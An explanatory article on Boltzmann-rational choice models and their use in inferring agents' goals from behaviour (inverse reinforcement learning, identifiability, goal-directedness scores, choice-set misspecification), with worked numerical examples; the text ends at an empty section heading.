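# Boltzmann-Rational Choice Models and Errors in Goal Inference

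## The noisy-rational model of choice

A Boltzmann-rational model of choice is a mathematical rule that links what an agent wants to what it does. The agent, which can be a person, an animal or a computer program, picks better options more often than worse ones but does not always pick the best. One number, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably it picks better options. The model is named after the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics, which has the same exponential form. Economists and psychologists use rules of this form to predict choices. Researchers in artificial intelligence often use the rule in reverse, observing an agent's actions and inferring which goal would make them likely. These methods are called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

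A courier standing halfway along a corridor, with a bakery at the east end and a post office at the west end, steps east. The courier probably wants something from the bakery, but might be bound for the post office and have turned the wrong way. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a similar puzzle, in which a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs in the other direction. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand that nobody noticed. To choose among such explanations, an observer needs some idea of how often a person with a given goal would act that way. A behavioural model expresses this idea as a rule that takes a goal as input and gives a probability for each action.

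### States, actions and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which models an agent that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step and represents the agent's goal. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The discounted total is the return, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

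Suppose the courier is in the middle square of a grid three squares high and five wide, with walls that turn the middle row into a corridor. The courier's goal is to reach the bakery, two squares to the east, and each move until then has a reward of −0.5. The action value, or Q-value, of a move is the total future reward expected from making that move now and acting well afterwards. Without discounting, going east has a Q-value of −1 because the courier reaches the bakery in two moves. Going west first has a Q-value of −2 because the trip takes four moves, one out and three back. West is only one unit worse than east because the calculation assumes that the courier turns round immediately.

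With γ at 0.9, the two values become −0.95 and −1.72, and the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.77, which makes the step east weaker evidence about the goal. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that modellers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

### The formula

A perfectly rational courier bound for the bakery goes east every time. For a Boltzmann-rational courier, the probability of an action a in a state s is

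P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))

Here Q(s,a) is the value of the action and β is the inverse temperature. The sum runs over every action a′ available in that state, so the probabilities add up to one. This function is called the softmax. If only two actions are available and their values differ by one unit, the better one has probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)). The right-hand column below shows the case where the corridor has no walls and the courier can also step north or south. Either step leads to a four-move trip, so both have the same value as west.

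| β | East, out of two options | East, out of four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows towards infinity it approaches perfect optimality. The odds of choosing east over west depend only on β and the difference between their values, regardless of the other options. They equal exp(β × difference), so for a difference of 1 they are about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 148 to 1 at β = 5. If the reward for every move is −5 instead of −0.5, and β is a tenth of what it was, all the probabilities stay the same. Choice data can therefore reveal only the product of the inverse temperature and the reward scale, as Pitis (2026) stresses in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, and a value of β is meaningful only for a given reward scale.

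### Where the formula came from

The noisy-rational model builds on an axiom about choice probabilities that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, states it roughly as follows: the relative odds of two alternatives stay the same when further alternatives become available. It follows that every option has a weight, and that its probability is its share of the total weight. If we further assume that an option's weight is an exponential function of its reward, we get the Luce–Shepard choice rule. *LESS is More* (2020) calls the same rule the "Boltzmann model" when it is applied to sequences of actions.

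The exponential form follows from assuming that the odds between two actions depend only on the gap in their values and rise with that gap. For three actions a, b and c, the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c, while the gaps add. Only an exponential function turns sums into products in this way. Pitis uses this argument, which goes back to Luce. It needs at least three actions; with two, any rising function of the gap would do.

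The economist Daniel McFadden reached the same formula from a different starting point. In his model, each option has an average utility plus a random term, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. For random terms drawn independently from one distribution, Luce's form follows if and only if that distribution is the extreme-value type now usually called the Gumbel. The agent makes no mistakes in this model, because each choice is the best one given the agent's utilities at that moment. McFadden notes that random-utility models can equally describe a population of people with different, fixed tastes. This is a problem for goal inference because the formula fits two explanations of the same action equally well. A step west might be a slip by someone bound for the bakery, or the right move for someone who wanted something else just then.

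McFadden also discusses a standing objection to Luce's axiom. Suppose people are split evenly between a bicycle and a pony, and a shop adds a second bicycle in another colour. The pony should keep about half of the choices, but the axiom implies that its share falls to a third.

Ramachandran and Amir brought the exponential rule into IRL in their 2007 paper *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They made the probability of an expert's action proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's value assuming optimal play afterwards and α is their confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They justified this form only by saying that it fitted their assumptions and was easy to reason with. They tested the method in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that had either stopped learning before reaching an optimal policy or planned only a fixed number of steps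 ahead. It recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that treats the expert as optimal. Neither kind of agent followed the exponential rule, so the test is mild evidence that the method still works under some mismatch, though both kinds were close to optimal.

A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probability distribution that fits the data with the fewest additional assumptions. In a deterministic world, this makes the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the principle to a single choice by someone who does well enough on average. If the only requirement is that the chooser's average reward fall short of the best possible by some fixed amount, the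 principle gives the Boltzmann distribution, with β determined by the size of the shortfall.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum also used the formula to model how people infer others' goals. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. A softmax planner run in reverse, with one fixed goal per path, produced ratings that correlated with theirs at 0.82. Allowing the goal to change along the way raised the correlation to 0.97. The fixed-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as noise, while the changing-goal model fitted best at β = 2. A heuristic that used only the dot's latest move reached a correlation of 0.96, so most of the mazes could not distinguish full inverse planning from a much simpler method. On paths with detours, the changing-goal model fitted people's judgements better than the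 heuristic did.

None of this shows that people, let alone AI systems, choose by the formula. The derivations depend on certain conditions, and the maze study is about how people interpret the behaviour of others. Pitis goes further than earlier work by deriving the softmax policy and its matching theory of long-run value together from axioms, but presents those axioms as a standard for designing agents, not as a description of human choice. Researchers still use the formula to describe how people choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of the people making those comparisons.

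### Three behavioural models

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes three behavioural models, one of which underlies most IRL algorithms. The simplest is optimality, which assumes that the agent always takes a best action, so a single action that is suboptimal for a goal rules that goal out. Boltzmann rationality allows for errors by applying the softmax to optimal action values. This is somewhat odd, because the agent may err now but values each action as if it will act optimally from the next step on.

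Under the maximum causal entropy model, the agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus for randomising, which is the expected sum of γ^t × (R + αH). Here R is the reward at step t, H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) and α is a weight equal to 1/β. The resulting policy is again a softmax, but the value of a state is now (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ) instead of the value of its best action, so a state with several good options is worth more than a state with only one. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the bonus allows the model to treat imperfect actions as random mistakes. "Causal" means that each choice depends only on what the agent could know at the time, and that the bonus counts only the randomness of those choices. Ordinary entropy, taken over whole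 paths, is the same in a deterministic world, but elsewhere it would also reward actions with uncertain outcomes and so make the modelled agent risk-seeking.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Under Boltzmann rationality, the driver is equally likely to take either branch at the first fork, and again where the shared stretch splits, so the separate road gets a probability of 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. Under maximum entropy, each road gets a third. The researchers fitted both models to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips kept out of the fitting, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route overlapped with 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, against 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann model. The gap is statistically significant but small, so the choice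 of model hardly matters for predicting routes. It matters more for inferring what drivers care about, because the Boltzmann model can give the road with the highest reward a lower probability than a worse one.

Papers also differ in what they call Boltzmann-rational. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) use the term for an agent whose value for each state is the softmax-weighted average of its action values, so the agent accounts for its own future errors when planning. With the courier's action values fixed at −1 and −2 and β set to 1, being in that square is worth −1 with optimal play, −1.27 under Chan and colleagues' average, and −0.69 under maximum causal entropy. The three values converge as β grows.

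### What the formula takes for granted

Using the formula to infer a goal requires assumptions that the notation tends to hide. One is that the sum in the denominator covers exactly the options the agent was choosing between. Removing the courier's walls changed those options and, at β = 1, lowered the probability of east from 0.73 to 0.48, even though the goal stayed the same.

The observer also assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. The action values come from a transition function, and the observer assumes that the agent knows this function and can carry out the actions in it. A courier who wrongly thinks the bakery is at the west end will walk west, and an observer with the true map will attribute the walk to noise or to business at the post office.

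Mistakes are independent under the formula, so the probability of a series of actions is the product of their separate probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir justify this assumption by supposing that the policy does not change over time. At β = 1 the courier turns west by mistake 27 per cent of the time, so ten such mistakes on ten separate visits have a probability of about two in a million. A courier with a fixed habit of turning left would make them routinely. Human errors often repeat in this way. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring among the departures from rationality that random noise cannot represent.

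Finally, larger mistakes are less likely in this model. At β = 1 the courier makes a one-unit mistake 27 per cent of the time and a three-unit mistake about 5 per cent of the time. By contrast, an agent that acts at random on a fixed fraction of its moves, as some learning programs do to explore, is as likely to make a large mistake as a small one. The formula also needs a value of β, and a wrong value makes the evidence look stronger or weaker than it is.

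A behavioural model is misspecified if it differs from the process that produced the behaviour, as it does when any of these assumptions fails. In Skalse and Abate's definition, an agent with true goal R produces behaviour g(R). The observer assumes that a function f maps goals to behaviour, and infers a goal R′ for which f(R′) matches what the agent did. If f and g differ, the model is misspecified, and R′ may or may not be close to R. More data will not bring R′ closer to R, because the definition already assumes unlimited data. Skalse and Abate cite measurable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models, and they doubt that any behavioural model will ever be completely free of misspecification outside narrow domains.

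## Computing which goal best explains a set of actions

To infer an agent's goal from its actions, an observer lists the goals the agent might have and uses a behavioural model to calculate how probable each goal would make those actions. The observer then uses Bayes' theorem to convert these probabilities into a posterior, which is the probability of each goal given the actions.

### From actions to a posterior

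The courier in the walled corridor has two candidate goals, the bakery two squares to the east and the post office two squares to the west. Each goal needs a prior, which is its probability before the observer has seen the courier move. If four out of five couriers in this corridor are going to the post office, the bakery has a prior of 0.2.

The observer next lists the courier's options, east and west, and computes their values under each goal. For the bakery, the values are −1 for east and −2 for west, as before, and for the post office they are swapped. At β = 1, the courier therefore steps east with probability 0.73 if the goal is the bakery and 0.27 if it is the post office. These probabilities are the likelihoods of the two goals.

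Suppose the courier steps east twice. The values are different on the second square, but the gap between them is still one unit, so the likelihoods are the same as before. Because the model treats choices as independent, the observer multiplies the likelihoods of the two steps. The observer then multiplies the result by the prior and normalises, dividing by the total so that the posterior adds up to one.

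| | Bakery | Post office |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood of one step east | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Likelihood of two steps east | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Prior × likelihood of two steps | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| Posterior after two steps | 0.65 | 0.35 |

After one step, the posterior for the bakery is only 0.40, so the post office is still the better guess. At β = 5, one step would raise the bakery's posterior to 0.97, because a courier that reliable rarely turns the wrong way.

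For a goal with reward function R and observed choices a₁, a₂, … in states s₁, s₂, …, the whole calculation is

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(βQ_R(sᵢ,aᵢ)) / Σ exp(βQ_R(sᵢ,a′))

where Π multiplies over the observed choices and Σ adds over the options at each choice. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses the same Boltzmann likelihood, points out that the probabilities of how the world responds to each action cancel, because they are the same under every goal. The sum over options does not cancel. A goal that makes every option more valuable raises the top of the fraction, and only the sum underneath prevents it from winning for that reason alone. Ramachandran and Amir treat this sum as a constant in their proof that the computation is fast, although it changes with the reward function.

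The sum also makes the options an agent passed over count as evidence. In one maze used by Baker and colleagues, a solid wall stood between a moving dot and the goals, and the shortest path to both A and B went around it. People gave A and B similar probabilities until the dot had cleared the wall. When the researchers put a gap in the wall and the dot still went around, people gave B a much lower probability early on, because a dot heading for B could have gone through the gap.

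Two goals are few enough to work through by hand. Ramachandran and Amir let every state have its own reward, so there are infinitely many candidates, and they need a prior that favours plausible patterns of reward. They suggest a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably do not matter to the agent, and one with peaks at both extremes if a few states are goals and the rest are not. Their program takes a random walk through a grid of possible reward functions. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward function and moves there with a probability that depends on how its posterior compares with the current one's. In the long run it visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior, without having to compute the total over all of them.

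Such a posterior often has several peaks, so Ramachandran and Amir prefer its mean to the most probable reward function. They prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss. That is useful to someone acting on the agent's behalf, but the mean can be a poor description of what the agent wants. If the courier wants either the bakery or the post office, the average of the two reward functions describes a courier with some interest in both, which is a possibility the observer never considered.

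### What the posterior leaves open

The bakery's probability of 0.65 is conditional on the courier having one of the two listed goals. If the courier was going to sit on a bench beside the bakery, the posterior would still add up to one, and steps that the bench explains just as well would count as evidence for the bakery. Adding the bench to the list would split probability between the bakery and the bench. More steps along the corridor would hardly help distinguish them, because only behaviour that differs between the two goals, such as stopping at the bench, can do that.

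IRL has had a more general ambiguity from the start. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of it for agents that behave optimally: a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour, rescaling a reward does not change behaviour, and two quite different rewards may share an optimal policy. The Boltzmann-rational model handles the constant reward well. If both options are equally good, the softmax gives each a probability of 0.5 at every step, so two steps east have a likelihood of 0.25, compared with 0.53 if the goal is the bakery. If the courier keeps going east, indifference soon becomes an implausible explanation.

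Rescaling is harder to remove. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c makes each action value c times as large, because an action value is a sum of rewards. Dividing β by c then leaves every choice probability unchanged, because (β/c) × cQ = βQ. The same is true under maximum causal entropy, where the value of a state is (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ). Replacing β with β/c and Q with cQ gives (c/β) log Σ exp(βQ), which is c times the old value. A prior that favours small rewards can fix the scale, but that scale comes from the prior rather than the data.

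Researchers usually deal with this by fixing one of the two quantities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) sets the noise scale to 1, so the inferred rewards are in units of noise. This is harmless for one agent but can mislead researchers when they compare several. In psychology experiments where people learn which option pays best, researchers often use β to measure how much a person explores. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (van Maanen and Miletić, 2020) shows that this interpretation depends on assuming that 100 points are worth the same to everyone. A person with a low fitted β may be choosing erratically or may not care much about points.

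Some changes to the reward cannot be detected from actions, even when β is known. Adding the same amount to the value of every option in a state leaves the softmax unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between values. Suppose the courier earns 3 extra units on entering the square next to the bakery and loses 3 on leaving it. From the middle of the corridor, the trip to the bakery is still worth −1, and from the square, both moves lose the same 3 units, so behaviour does not change. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends.

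Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove exactly what an observer who knows β and the agent's full policy still cannot determine about the reward. Under both the Boltzmann-rational and the maximum causal entropy model, the policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and changes that move reward between the possible results of an action without altering its average. For example, if a lift stops at either of two floors with equal probability, a courier who gains 2 units of reward on either floor will use it as often as one who gains 4 on one floor and nothing on the other.

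Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants from the answer. If the aim is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, every reward function that fits the full policy will do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction between imitating an agent and understanding what motivates it, which is the only one of the two that requires inferring its real preferences. The choice of reward function also matters if the environment changes. If the lift is reprogrammed so that it always stops at the first floor, it is worth 2 to one courier and 4 to the other, though nothing in their past behaviour distinguished them. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if rewards can depend on where an action leads, data from one environment provide essentially no information about the reward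 for actions whose effects are different in another.

The data also can't establish why the agent departs from the best action. An agent with McFadden's random utilities never errs, while another agent might deliberately randomise to earn the entropy bonus. Kang proves that over a series of choices, both produce the same distribution of states and actions if the random terms and the bonus are on matching scales, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

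More varied observations narrow down the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for agents with an entropy bonus, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In practice, the observer may not have that much control. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal if the observer sees everything and can design the environments, and the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly. The paper questions whether these conditions hold for agents built on language models, and looks for traces of goals inside the model instead.

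### Scoring a goal against random choice

A posterior ranks the listed goals but does not show whether even the best of them predicts behaviour well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. The score is how much better we predict the system's actions by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random, with β set to the value that predicts best.

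In their example a mouse stands in the middle of a short track, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The candidate goal is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. For a given β, the softmax says that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability

exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β))

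This equals 0.8 when exp(2β) = 4, so the best β is log 2, or about 0.69. To measure how well the fitted model predicts the mouse, we average the log probability it assigns to each action, weighted by how often the mouse takes that action, which gives 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A model of random choice assigns each direction a probability of one half, so its average is log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

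An infinite β best predicts a mouse that always gets the cheese. The model then gives every action the mouse takes a probability of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the score is 0.69. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores zero. The scores also measure the strength of evidence for cheese-seeking over random movement. Ten runs by the 0.8 mouse typically favour cheese-seeking by about 7 to 1 (the exponential of 1.9), and ten runs by the perfect mouse favour it by 1,024 to 1.

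Fitting β also makes the score independent of the reward scale. If MacDermott and colleagues had fixed β at 1, the average log-probability for the perfect mouse would have been −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, even though the mouse's behaviour was the same. With a fitted β, doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the score unchanged. Reversing the sign of the utilities doesn't change the score either, since β may be negative. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time therefore also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, and the researchers suggest making the score negative in such cases if that seems wrong.

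For agents that make a series of choices, the calculation alternates between two operations. The first is soft value iteration, which takes a guess at β and computes the maximum causal entropy values by working backwards. At the last step, the value of an action is its expected reward. At each earlier step, it is the expected reward plus (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ) for the state that follows, where Q stands for the values already computed. A softmax over the results gives the model's policy. In tasks with no last step, one can start from arbitrary values and repeat the update. Kang shows that each repetition multiplies the error by at most the discount factor.

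The other operation improves β. The slope of the prediction score with respect to β is the agent's average utility minus the average utility of the model's policy. If the agent's average is higher, β is too low and should rise. The 0.8 mouse has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If β starts at 0, where the model's average is zero, and the full difference is added at each step, β goes to 0.60, 0.66, and 0.68, and approaches 0.69. The score has a single peak as β varies, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower one.

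When an observer has no particular goal in mind, the researchers use a small neural network to represent the utility of each state. They adjust its weights and β together to search for the utility function that makes the behaviour most predictable. The search can miss the best function, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the best possible score.

### How a better score can go to the wrong goal

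MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. A wind blows it one extra square upwards 30 per cent of the time. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

The first experiment used agents that chose at random on a fixed fraction of their moves. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 when 10% of moves were random to 0.95 at 30% and 0.20 at 50%, and was close to zero beyond that. The score for the best utility function the network could find fell from 26.1 to 11.0 and 2.9 at the same fractions. The measure therefore falls as behaviour becomes more random, as it should.

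A fully optimal agent scored 37.8 for the environment's reward, so a small share of random moves removed nearly all of the score. A utility function generated by the network still reached 26.1. This is likely because random moves include harmful steps towards the cliff as often as harmless ones. The softmax can fit such moves only with a low β, at which it predicts very little. So the reward these agents were pursuing, apart from their random moves, looked like a poor explanation of their actions.

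The second experiment used only optimal agents and made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to as many as four, along the top row and the last column.

| Length of goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal region widens, the score for the true reward drops by about half, though it rises slightly at the end. It drops because more ways of behaving do well when the region is wider, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the best utility function found barely changes. The optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path much better than the true reward does.

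The inferred goal here is spurious even though the agent is optimal and the observer knows its options and how the world works. At a length of four, the narrow goal beats the true one by 16.5 nats over an average run, or odds of about 15 million to one. A simpler case shows how such odds arise. Suppose a courier can deliver to any of four equally close doors and always uses the first, out of habit. The model gives the first door a probability of one quarter if the goal allows any door, whatever β is, and close to 1 if the goal allows only the first. Each delivery therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow goal by nearly four, and after five deliveries they are about a thousand to one. Under the softmax, an indifferent agent spreads its choices evenly, so any regular way of breaking ties looks like a preference.

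The same bias toward nearby explanations affects intermediate goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through an intermediate state, its score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. For example, if a courier's actions affect whether the post office gets opened only by affecting whether the courier has the key, the courier will score at least as high for having the key as for opening the post office.

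The score therefore depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. If the variables are the agent's own actions, any agent that never randomises gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative. An agent may also get a low score because the observer did not measure what it was pursuing. The level of detail matters too, since whether the mouse got the cheese and how much it ate are different variables. The researchers advise reading the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score does not show that the agent has no goal.

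Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that this dependence goes deeper, and that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. They give the example of a maze with no cheese in it, where random wandering is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. The score is zero for every mouse in that maze, as it should be when movements carry no information about cheese, so this example is not much of a problem for it. A more serious problem is their question of whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the same moves are best for all of these goals, we cannot tell from the mouse's behaviour which one it has, and CliffWorld shows that when the best moves differ slightly, the score can favour the wrong goal.

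MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score measures behaviour only in the situations the agent encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment. A spurious goal may predict behaviour well in one setting only because it coincides with the real goal there. In CliffWorld, blocking the nearest goal squares would reveal the difference, because an agent with the wide goal would head for another goal square. The researchers suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they did not try them.

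## Listing the options the agent was choosing between

The softmax sums over every option on the observer's list, so options the agent did not choose count as evidence against any goal that would have made them attractive. An unchosen option provides no such evidence if the agent could not have taken it or never thought of it.

Suppose one goal values option x at 1 and option y at 0, a rival goal values them the other way round, and β is 2. The agent picks x with probability 0.88 if it has the first goal and 0.12 if it has the rival goal. Seeing the agent pick x once therefore favours the first goal by exp(2) to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and seeing it pick x five times favours that goal by exp(10) to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. But if y was never available, an agent with either goal would have picked x every time, so the true odds are 1 to 1 however often it picks x.

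Adding an option to the list multiplies the likelihood of the observed choice by the probability that the agent would not have picked the added option. Adding y multiplies it by 0.88 under the x goal and by 0.12 under the rival goal, which is where the 7.4 comes from. An added option that is equally likely under both goals leaves the odds unchanged. The opposite mistake is to omit an option the agent had, which can make the observer miss evidence of the agent's goal. If y was available and the observer lists only x, the odds stay at 1 to 1 when they should be 7.4 to 1.

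Steinhardt and Evans warned in a 2017 essay that an observer who wrongly thinks an agent can take some action may conclude that the agent strongly values not taking it. The agent may know of the action but be unable to take it, or may overlook it. Overlooking options seems to be common among people. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examines which deductibles households choose for car insurance. Its model of risk preferences can explain the households' choices only if more than three in four of them considered just some of the deductibles on offer.

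### Five kinds of wrong list

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that has more peanuts but dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use this example to introduce a classification of such errors. They classify them by how the robot's list of options overlaps with the person's choice set, and by whether the person could have picked the option from either list that best serves the person's true goal. They leave out cases where the person picks something that is not on the robot's list, because the robot would then detect that its list was wrong and could fall back on safe behaviour.

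| Class | Robot's list compared with the choice set | Best option is in | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Contains only part of it | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | Contains all of it and more | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps; each has options the other lacks | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | Contains all of it and more | Robot's list only | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlaps; each has options the other lacks | Robot's list only | 2.059 |

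There is no class B1, because a list that contains only part of the choice set cannot include options outside that set.

The regret figures come from simulations in four 20-by-20 grids whose squares contain varying amounts of lava. A path starts in the top left corner and has up to 35 moves to reach a goal square in the bottom right. The robot knows that the goal square is worth 2, and has to infer from one demonstrated path how much the person likes or dislikes lava and each additional step. For each class and grid, the researchers randomly drew six pairs of lists from a pool of paths that were optimal for some reward function. A simulated person demonstrated the best path on the right list, and the robot interpreted it with the Boltzmann-rational model and the wrong list. Regret is the true reward that the robot loses by planning with the resulting beliefs instead of those it would have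 had with the right list, so negative regret means that the wrong list helped.

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to the robot's plan. The high mean for B3 comes from a few runs with very high regret. The worst, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of the mean over 24 runs. The lists also affected the robot's confidence, which tended to be too high in classes A1 and A3 and too low in A2 and B2.

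### How a wrong list can reverse the goal

In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the person can demonstrate only two paths, both poor, and picks the one with slightly less lava. On a B3 list, this path is the longest and has the most lava, so the robot infers that the person likes long paths and lava, when the person dislikes both. A B2 list also contains the rejected path, which has more lava, so the robot correctly infers that the person dislikes lava. It still wrongly infers that the person likes long paths, because the list includes shorter ones with just as much lava.

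For example, a courier who dislikes puddles knows of two routes, one with four puddles and one with five, and takes the one with four. The courier has never heard of a third route, which has only one puddle. The observer considers two possible goals, one that values each puddle at −1 and one that values each at +1, and sets β to 1.

| Routes on the observer's list | Class | Odds after one trip |
|---|---|---|
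| 4 and 5 puddles | Correct list | 2.7 to 1 that the courier dislikes puddles |
| 1 and 4 puddles | B3 | 20 to 1 that the courier likes puddles |
| 1, 4 and 5 puddles | B2 | 5.7 to 1 that the courier likes puddles |

Adding the five-puddle route to the B3 list weakens the wrong conclusion but does not reverse it. The error comes mostly from including the much better route that the courier overlooked, which is on both of the wrong lists.

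Some errors cancel on average. Suppose the person would pick the same path from either of two lists. If we swap the robot's list with the person's choice set, the right and wrong inferences also swap and the regret changes sign, which is why the figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if every pair of lists is as likely as its swapped version. The errors don't cancel this way if the observer always errs in the same direction. A wrong list can help because one demonstration leaves even a correctly informed robot uncertain, and the error may happen to push its beliefs towards the truth.

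Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large list, which makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. The evidence for this is thin. The average benefit in class A2 is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 runs, which is hard to distinguish from no benefit. They also sampled most of their choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They tested one realistic bias, in a fifth grid, where the person considers only paths that end at the goal square because "goal" sounds like the place to stop. The robot's list also included one path that avoided the lava and did not end at the goal. This is an error towards a large list, and its regret was 0.666, about three times the average for B2.

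### Whether to err towards a longer or shorter list

Work in economics suggests erring towards listing too few options rather than too many. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, explain that if a researcher adds options consumers did not consider, softmax estimates of their preferences generally stay wrong however much data there is. Estimates that use only some of the options consumers did consider can still converge on the true preferences.

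This follows from Luce's axiom. Suppose an agent chooses among x, y and z, and the observer lists only x and y and ignores every occasion on which the agent picks z. The odds of x over y are the same with or without z, so the remaining choices still point to the right goal in the long run, although the observer loses the information in the ignored choices. If the observer instead lists z when the agent never considered it, every choice counts against the goals that favour z, and the error grows with the data. Listing only options the agent certainly considered also rules out a B3 error, which requires the list to contain an option the agent lacked.

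The argument above depends on the softmax being right about how people choose and, as Guevara (2026) points out in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, on how the researcher shortens the list. If there are ten options and the researcher keeps the chosen one and two of the other nine at random, each pair has a 1 in 36 chance of being kept, whichever option the person chose, and the estimates need no correction. If the probability of getting a particular list depends on which of its options the person chose, the estimates generally need correcting. This is easy to get wrong. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) published a correction to their survey because one of its methods needed a stricter rule for building the lists.

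Guevara proposes listing the options that the same person has chosen before. He proves that this gives the right preferences as the numbers of people and past choices grow, provided that the options, their attributes and people's tastes stay the same. In simulations, five past choices per person seemed to be enough, but the method failed when attributes varied from one choice to the next. Another drawback for goal inference is that the list omits any option a person considers but always rejects, even though those rejections are informative.

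### Near-copies of the same option

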